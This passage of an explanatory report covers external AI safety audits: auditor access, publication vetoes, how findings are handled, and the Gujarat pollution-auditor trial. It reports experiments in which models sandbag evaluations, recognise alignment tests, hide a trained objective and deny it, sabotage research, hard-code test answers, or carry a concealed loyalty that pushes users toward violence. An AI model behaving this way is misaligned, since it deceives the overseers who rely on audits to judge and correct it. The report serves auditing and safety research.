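# External audits of AI safety: access, incentives and what happens to the findings

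## What an outside auditor of AI safety does and needs

In an external audit of AI safety, people whom an AI company does not employ examine its models, records or safety procedures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a few other companies train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, and mostly judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough to use or sell. Outside auditors check part of that judgement. Some work at research nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests how much models can do on their own. Others work at specialist security firms or for government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The field is young and has few settled standards, and companies have mostly given auditors access voluntarily.

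### What the companies check themselves

Safety procedures look broadly similar across AI companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages. Staff first test the model's capabilities, such as whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and compare the results with a threshold. If the model crosses it, the company adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters out such requests and dangerous answers, and limits who gets access. Staff then test whether the safeguards hold, and someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training. Afterwards, the company keeps monitoring customers and the models its own staff use. Some companies also write a risk report, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a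 model is acceptably low.

Every step of an audit involves judgement. A test meant to measure weapons-making ability may measure knowledge of textbook microbiology instead, and a model may score just below a threshold even though a slightly harder test would have shown the model crossing it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to discount a company's assessment of its own safety. First, people who build a system bring the same blind spots to assessing it, and close-knit teams easily talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, the company gains from a release, so safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Neither reason assumes that anyone is lying. Published results also rarely give the exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful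 assessment from a careless one.

Company staff know their systems far better than any outsider could, so the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it. That seems right, but while inside knowledge makes a verdict more likely to be correct, it does little to help a customer, an insurer or a government judge whether the verdict is correct.

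### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing an organisation

People use the word "audit" for at least three jobs. In a model test, outsiders give the model tasks or attack its safeguards, and report how it behaves. In a review, they read the company's reasoning and evidence and judge whether its conclusion follows. In an audit of the organisation, they examine the company's conduct, including who makes release decisions, whether staff follow the written rules, which models run internally, and how well the company guards its secrets.

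The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts outside work into three functions: robustness, confirmation and supplementation. In robustness work, outsiders test the model with their own methods, including adversarial testing, in which they look for ways around the safeguards as a criminal would. In confirmation, they examine the company's own assessment. They may re-run its tests, ask whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or trace the whole argument from test results to safety claim. In supplementation, they lend the company expertise or extra hands, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for staff to use. This can improve the company's work a good deal, but it yields no independent verdict, so a list of outside experts in a company's release documents is not by itself evidence of an audit.

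Reviews rely on documents, which, as the Forum itself points out, describe the safeguards a company meant to build and may not match the ones it runs. A reviewer who only reads is also unlikely to discover an attack that nobody at the company thought of. Model tests provide more direct evidence, but only about the version and settings that the testers had.

Brundage and colleagues centre their report on auditing the organisation, which the Forum leaves outside its report. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which people take a true finding about one part of a company as true of the whole. An auditor might clear the public chatbot without examining an internal tool that has far wider permissions. Staff might loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation might still do harm once software strings many of its actions together. The public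 service might be well defended while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the filters. According to their survey, outside assessments at the end of 2025 still dealt mostly with models and seldom with governance or safety culture. They propose graded assurance levels so that readers can tell how deep an audit went.

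### What the auditor can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things auditors need: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access is the shallowest kind of access to a model. The auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, an auditor might ask for code that exploits a known software flaw and then run it. Working code demonstrates a dangerous capability, but a failure shows much less, because a different prompt might have succeeded and nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Black-box methods are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. Most outside evaluators still work this way, often with the same product that any customer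 can use.

When a model declines a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testers can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request however harmful, and switching off the filters around the model also helps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cybersecurity and biosecurity testers models both with and without safeguards. Testing the unprotected version shows how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards failed, and comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards reduce that risk.

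Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who can read that text may find that a reassuring result is less reassuring than it looked. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when good scores might lead the company to strip out knowledge or block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), though, Apollo's reading of the reasoning turned up moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against 0% in comparison samples. A tester with the answers alone would have reported a clean pass. Reasoning text has limits of its own, since a model might pursue a bad aim without ever spelling it out. (Charnock and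 colleagues class both helpful-only models and visible reasoning as forms of black-box access, because the tester still sees only text. The difference in what they reveal is large enough to keep them apart.)

White-box access lets an auditor inspect or modify the model itself, including its weights and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. The auditor can look for internal patterns that accompany false statements, then check for those patterns in answers that read as honest. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a supposedly missing skill comes back. Intermediate "grey-box" access might let an auditor see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Deeper access should in principle catch more faults, and researchers have measured the gain by planting faults in models and scoring auditors on whether they find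 them. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, because someone who can see a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it. Companies can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and having auditors work through a controlled interface or on site.

Information access covers non-public records and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, a critique by one of its internal teams and samples of test data, and its staff answered questions in writing and on calls. METR asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, what it knew about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR could not have learned these things by prompting the finished model. But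 the answers came from the company, and an auditor who cannot check them against logs or other records has to trust that they are accurate.

Time limits what auditors can do with the rest of their access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers mostly run the tests they already have and catch the obvious problems. With more time, they can build new tests, repeat failed ones and recheck results that look settled. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut in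 the test. The computing budget also affects what testers find. When the British institute raised the allowance on a set of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing. Long evaluations cause delay, however, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version under test is no longer the one it releases.

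Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. Supervising auditors takes staff time, and they could leak trade secrets or lose control of a model without safeguards. In 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured environment for outside cybersecurity tests had let its models reach the public internet, and it promised to review its approach. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms and audit trails, can probably contain most of these risks.

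### Who controls what the public reads

An auditor who has seen confidential material almost always gives the company some say over publication. The mildest arrangement is publication review, which lets the company read the text before release, usually to protect secrets. Review can also improve accuracy, since staff will spot factual mistakes. But the company can also use it to put pressure on the auditor's conclusions, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

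A redaction right goes further by letting the company remove specified information from the published text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company was allowed to decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose but, METR wrote, "had no editorial control". Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the gaps matter. METR stated publicly that, apart from removals noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Its 2025 review of Anthropic's report gave more detail, assessing the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, how they balanced secrecy and openness, and whether any were relevant to METR's disagreements with the company.

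A publication veto is the right to stop publication altogether. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 include one, which requires assessors to submit research for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo and others have published after going through the review. But the clause does not limit refusals to those grounds. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality from non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has already released publicly. Control is therefore tightest before release, when a bad finding could still affect the release decision. A veto also prevents outsiders from distinguishing an audit that found nothing from one that the company suppressed.

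### The route of a finding

When an auditor finds a problem, several people or organizations have to handle the finding before it makes anyone safer, and it can stall with any of them.

An auditor who finds a flaw reports it to the company with enough detail for staff to reproduce it, and rates its severity. METR's 2025 review used three grades, based on how much an issue weakened the risk report's argument. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant one introduced meaningful uncertainty about some claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical one was likely to affect it. Someone testing safeguards would more naturally rate a flaw by how much harm it allows and how easily an attacker could use it.

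The company then needs to put a named person in charge of the problem, because if a whole department accepts a finding, nobody may fix it. That person either fixes the problem or explains why not, and either can be a respectable outcome. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the others.

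After a fix, the auditor re-tests to check that the reported failure is gone. If the fix was to a safeguard, the auditor repeats the original attack with variations, since a hasty patch may block only the wording in the auditor's report. If it was to a written argument, the auditor reads the new version. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a second review as Anthropic revised the report, and promised to update its review if further changes materially affected its opinion.

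Disclosure comes last, so if the company fixes everything before publication, the public report may describe a system with hardly any faults without showing how many the auditor first found. METR dealt with this in its 2025 review by giving both counts. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 and 3. Anthropic's revisions account for much of the drop, though some of the issues in the later list were new.

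### Three questions for any audit

The value of a clean result depends on what the auditors could see. A week of black-box testing that finds no problems is weak evidence that none exist.

An auditor may be reluctant to report a failure if it depends on the company for fees, the next contract and continued access to unreleased models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and makes no payment conditional on results. Brundage and colleagues consider payment regardless of results necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still suspect that critical findings will lose it future work. The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

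After an audit, the company might repair a safeguard, delay a release, rewrite a procedure or publish its reasons for refusing to make changes. It might also change nothing, no matter how much the auditors saw or how frankly they reported it.

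## Experiments with planted faults: how access changes what auditors find

It is impossible to know how many faults a real audit misses, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and giving it to auditors who do not know what the fault is. The auditors in these experiments had nothing to lose by reporting a fault, so the results show how access and skill affect what auditors find, but not whether incentives affect what they report. Testing that takes a different design. Most of the experiments come from Anthropic or researchers working with it, which is a reason to treat the auditors' successes with some caution.

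The argument about access predates most of these games. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for white-box access, including fine-tuning (training the model a little further). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but puts more emphasis on its advantages: the same tests work whatever is inside the model, the answers show how the system would behave in use, and the company takes fewer risks than it would by giving auditors access to the model's internals. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box access.

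### The model that played to its grader

Most later work builds on the game described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which summarises a paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The planted fault involved reward models, which are AIs that developers often use in training to score a chatbot's answers roughly as human raters would. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that reward models make all 52, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five without being trained to, which was the evidence that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers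 also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team got no training data. After the teams had searched open-endedly for a while, the organisers told them one of the 52 strange behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and identify the full set.

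Three teams found the planted fault. They started by chatting with the model and listing its many quirks. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When they made an answer begin like a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Some teams used a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool that breaks a network's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the fastest team, one researcher did it in 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features that became active, and found one that led to the training documents about reward-model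 errors.

Those documents determined which teams succeeded. A team that had found them could read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The only team that failed was the one without the training data.

The 90-minute win is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appeared. It astonished Anthropic's researchers, but they later found the incriminating documents just as well by using the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Interpretability did better on a harder version of the problem. Given an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate, semantic search returned more recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model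 to add chocolate.

Anthropic advises against reading much into the ranking of the four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong. Still, the only clear difference in the teams' results corresponded to whether they had access to the training data.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues reran the same game with an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single run solved the game 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate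 to 42%. Both figures probably overstate the agent's ability somewhat, since the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

A second agent worked more broadly, holding hundreds of probing conversations at once without being told what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. The test was also fairly easy. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, the researchers had put the ten behaviours into the model's standing instructions instead of training them in. Anthropic considered only one of the three missed behaviours relevant to sabotage. In that case, the model passively underperformed on research tasks, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

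*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) showed how much the human reader matters. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. They ran Petri, Anthropic's open-source automated auditor, with the settings of a real pre-release audit and collected about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

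Without that researcher, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had evidence on the other two and had almost always marked the individual conversations correctly. But all five models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, and this obscured the sabotage in the overall summary and average scores. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An outside auditor given only a company's summary scores, without the transcripts, would have cleared two saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that they had not trained the models to conceal anything.

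### Fifty-six faulty models

A single planted fault may happen to suit one auditing method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by installing each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, showed up in almost any conversation. Others appeared only in particular settings. For example, one model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

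| What the agent could use | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user-message sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training not to confess may have less effect. "Automated" means a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together. When the agent had to use the same techniques by hand, they gave it no benefit beyond ordinary chat.

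The winning methods all count as black-box, but they require more access than a customer's chat window provides, because the auditor has to control the raw format of the conversation. The table's first row covers outsiders who have only the ordinary product.

White-box tools helped with some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On one model that was selectively hostile to AI regulation, the auditing agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but 15 with automated prefilling. On models given a stricter kind of training against confession, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse. In the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

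The researchers examined why useful tools so often failed to help. Sometimes the agent ignored a tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion. Some tools misled it. Honesty steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more candid, often produced confessions to faults the model did not have, and the agent spent time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and missed things that those agents found. In other runs, the agent had the evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

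In all of these experiments, the auditor was one small model from 2025. A stronger agent might well learn more from noisy white-box results, so the ranking of tools could change quickly.

The choice of planted fault matters at least as much as the choice of tool. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent examined 163 models with planted biases. The more a model tended to put its bias into words, the more often black-box questioning found it (a correlation of 0.79). A benchmark made up of models that do this will therefore favour black-box auditing. Results can also depend on what the auditor is told. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) is about automated auditors that try to draw out a specified behaviour, such as a coding agent making a project's checks report success when it has not done the work. In one condition, the auditor could also look up how the same agent had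 behaved on a published benchmark. Results were sensitive to such context, which suggests that two audits with the same tool may not be comparable unless both auditors publish the instructions and context they gave it.

### A game the auditors lost

In most of these exercises the auditors knew that something was wrong and only had to find out what. Real auditors also have to recognise a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included sound models, run by Britain's AI Security Institute with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during tests, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A team of three or four auditors received five models and their test results. Two models underperformed on at least one test, and a password that only the opposing team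 knew restored their full performance, which proved that the ability was there. The other three were benign, though two had oddities, such as using many double negatives or switching languages partway through their reasoning.

The auditors had the models' weights but no information about training. For comparison, they also had a weaker model they knew to be sound. In the first phase they spent up to 160 person-hours, about a working week for four people, which is at least as much time as some outside testers have had with a commercial model. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and ran probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

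The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models, and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

According to the researchers' own analysis, the main reason was that the team relied on transcripts and prompting. Harmless oddities looked suspicious in the transcripts, while Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest errors of a weaker model. The white-box probes did give the team the evidence it needed, pointing to Cedar on many of the tests. But they also raised false alarms over the oddities, and the team found their scores hard to interpret and validate, so it gave them little weight, which was sensible at the time.

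In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training Cedar on one worked example of a test question restored its hidden performance, and the team reversed its verdict. It also withdrew its suspicion of one benign model. Yet its final score was only two out of five, because it now cleared the other sandbagger, Oak. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could train any model on those. Later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have exposed Oak. Even with more time, at least one benign model would probably still have looked like a sandbagger, since training on an example sometimes improves an honest model as well.

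The experiment tested only one team of auditors, against people who designed the models to beat them. This is more like a developer deliberately deceiving its testers than a fault arising by accident, and Taylor and colleagues say accidental faults may be easier to detect.

### Was black-box access the problem?

The experiments support Casper and colleagues' narrow claim that black-box access is not enough. The best black-box tool in *AuditBench* missed the fault in 42% of runs, even with ten guesses allowed, and the British team's reading and prompting led it to a confident but wrong recommendation. The evidence that white-box access would have prevented these failures is much weaker. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones in *AuditBench*, and the British auditors failed even though they had the model's weights throughout.

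Two kinds of access did make a visible difference. One is permission to train the model, which exposed Cedar; the case for white-box access included fine-tuning from the start. The other is access to training data, which does not require seeing the network's internals. In Anthropic's first game, the winning teams had this access and the losing team did not. It may also explain why Bricken and colleagues found interpretability tools so valuable when *AuditBench* did not. Their agent could trace a suspicious feature back to a document and read it, whereas the *AuditBench* agent could only question the model. This is a guess, since the studies also differ in other ways.

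Companies guard this kind of information closely. When Anthropic published its 2025 sabotage risk report, it removed passages on how it filters training data and trains its models, among other things. METR thought those removals were justified.

### Rare and subtle faults

A model that puts chocolate in sushi is easy to catch, because anyone who asks it for a recipe can see the fault. METR made this objection in more general terms in its October 2025 review, after Anthropic had cited the reward-model game and its automated rerun as grounds for confidence in its own audits. METR found it unsurprising that people and AI agents could catch behaviours "as broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising" as those, especially with access to the training data. It thought the experiments gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated kinds of misalignment.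 METR graded the point as minor.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have since tested a fault of the kind METR had in mind. They trained three small open models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, but only when the acts would benefit a particular politician and the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of conversations where both conditions held, and almost never otherwise.

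The researchers used familiar auditing methods, including direct questions, prefilling and Petri, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance. When the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, the five fixed questioning techniques never found it in 30 attempts per technique on each model. They still found nothing when the auditor also knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew which politician was involved, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time, but an auditor who knows that already has most of the answer. Petri could not distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones at the first three levels of knowledge.

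Training data was again more revealing. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. The planted examples stood out even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although the ratings became less precise as the share fell. These examples encouraged things like terrorism, so they were easy to recognise as harmful, and a subtler fault might be harder to spot in the data. The researchers tested no white-box tools, so their result supports the case against relying on black-box access but doesn't show that examining the model's internals would have worked.

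Anthropic's nearest thing to an answer is in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. There Anthropic concludes that its methods catch "at least the large majority" of the planted behaviours it has studied, at least in weaker models. To the earlier games it adds the sabotage experiment and a study of four Claude models whose misalignment came out of realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training, with no invented quirk. The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models, and a short manual review found seriously deceptive behaviour in each of them. (It found some in the comparison models too, though less.)

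This partly answers the complaint that planted faults are artificial, but it does much less to address rarity. Anthropic acknowledges that it worked hard to make the fault difficult to discover only in the first game, and that it has not repeated all of these tests with its newest auditing tools or on models based on its most capable ones. It also thinks its interpretability researchers would probably not notice misalignment that stays inactive in the situations they happen to study, which concedes much of METR's point.

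In its sabotage risk report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR marked its own view of that claim as "uncertain" in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It pointed to milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also recommended that Anthropic keep some auditing techniques in reserve and never tune a model or a test against them, so that a good result from those techniques would be stronger evidence.

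## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: what changed when the client stopped choosing and paying

Experiments on AI auditing have so far provided little evidence on whether auditors still report failures when doing so could lose them a client. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) collected 104 audits from 25 people, but it did not tie pay to detection or compare pay schemes.

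Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to design a two-year randomised trial that tested different incentives for auditors of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the trial.

### When plants hired their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited in three seasons, for about a day each time, and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler gases. The firm then sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

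On paper, the system had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for false reports. Gujarat thus required both accreditation and rotation, which is more than many other industries do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in several fields and found some form of accreditation wherever the audited party picks and pays the auditor, but compulsory rotation in only a minority.

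Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the regulator did not follow up on them.

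Duflo and colleagues checked the accuracy of the reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings. For suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found 19%. If plants had been carefully keeping their emissions just under the limit, the engineers would have found the same cluster. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

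### The new system

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant had to accept that auditor and could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. Regardless of the findings, a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work with a small margin.

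The researchers also introduced back-checks. For a random 20% of readings, engineers visited the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the chance of a back-check but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the first year there was no stated penalty for a mismatch.

In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

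### Truer reports and cleaner plants

Late in the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat the auditors' measurements at plants in both groups. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the rate fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. They still shifted some readings to just under the limit. For smoke, 39% of their readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of plants.

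In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm tended to report more pollution at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall for air and water pollutants together. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect also depends somewhat on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues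 capped the most extreme readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, since a plant had reason to fear an honest audit only if the regulator would act against it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

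Duflo and colleagues cannot say which change mattered most, because they introduced random assignment, fixed pay and back-checks together and their sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, but this comparison is over time and not randomised. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a surprise back-check there. The economists doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because an unmonitored auditor could keep the extra money without doing better audits.

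Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie (2019), in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, adds that the revised scheme has academic auditors recheck the work. (3ie, a non-profit organisation, supported the original experiment, so neither account is a disinterested one.)

India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, keep the random assignment of auditors but leave audit fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business under audit) among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Better audits may still go unread, since audit findings in India rarely become public and often sit unused, as Nivit Kumar Yadav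 of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, points out in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

### The auditor's choice as an inequality

The incentives in Gujarat can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose an auditor has found a failure and is deciding whether to report it. If the auditor cares only about money, it reports when

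*p* × *C* + *R* > *L*

Here *p* is the chance that someone will catch the auditor hiding the failure, *C* is what the auditor would lose if caught, *R* is any reward for reporting the failure, and *L* is the income the auditor can expect to lose by reporting it.

The numbers below are invented. An audit firm expects $500,000 of future work from an AI company. If it reports a serious failure, its chance of losing that work rises by 40 percentage points, so *L* is $200,000. Getting caught would cost it $1 million in business from everyone else, but the chance of getting caught is 5%. In the second design, a central fund pays and the company doesn't choose its auditor, which cuts the chance of losing the work to 2%. In the third, the company still chooses and pays, but back-checks raise the chance of getting caught to 25%. In the fourth, the company chooses and pays, and an outside body offers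 a $100,000 bounty for a serious failure.

| Design (invented figures) | Expected cost of getting caught | Reward | Expected income lost | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $50,000 | $0 | $200,000 | Hide it |
| Random assignment, pooled pay | $50,000 | $0 | $10,000 | Report it |
| Client pays, with back-checks | $250,000 | $0 | $200,000 | Report it |
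| Client pays, with a bounty | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Hide it |

The bounty would have to exceed $150,000 to change the auditor's decision. The back-checks are barely enough to deter the auditor from hiding a failure, and they depend on a reliable second measurement. If a back-check caught a hidden failure only half the time, the chance of getting caught would fall to 15% and the expected cost to $150,000, and the auditor would hide the failure again.

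The table, where pooled pay looks like the cheapest solution, starts after the auditor has found a failure and so leaves out the cost of searching for one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a serious failure exists, and a thorough search that would certainly find it costs $60,000. An auditor on pooled pay who skips the search risks an expected loss of $15,000 (30% of $50,000), so skipping is the better deal. Adding back-checks raises the expected loss to $75,000 (30% of $250,000), which makes the search worth doing. Duflo and colleagues likewise describe the parts of their package as complementary. Without back-checks, for instance, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay by paying the auditor on the side.

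### Bias that auditors do not notice

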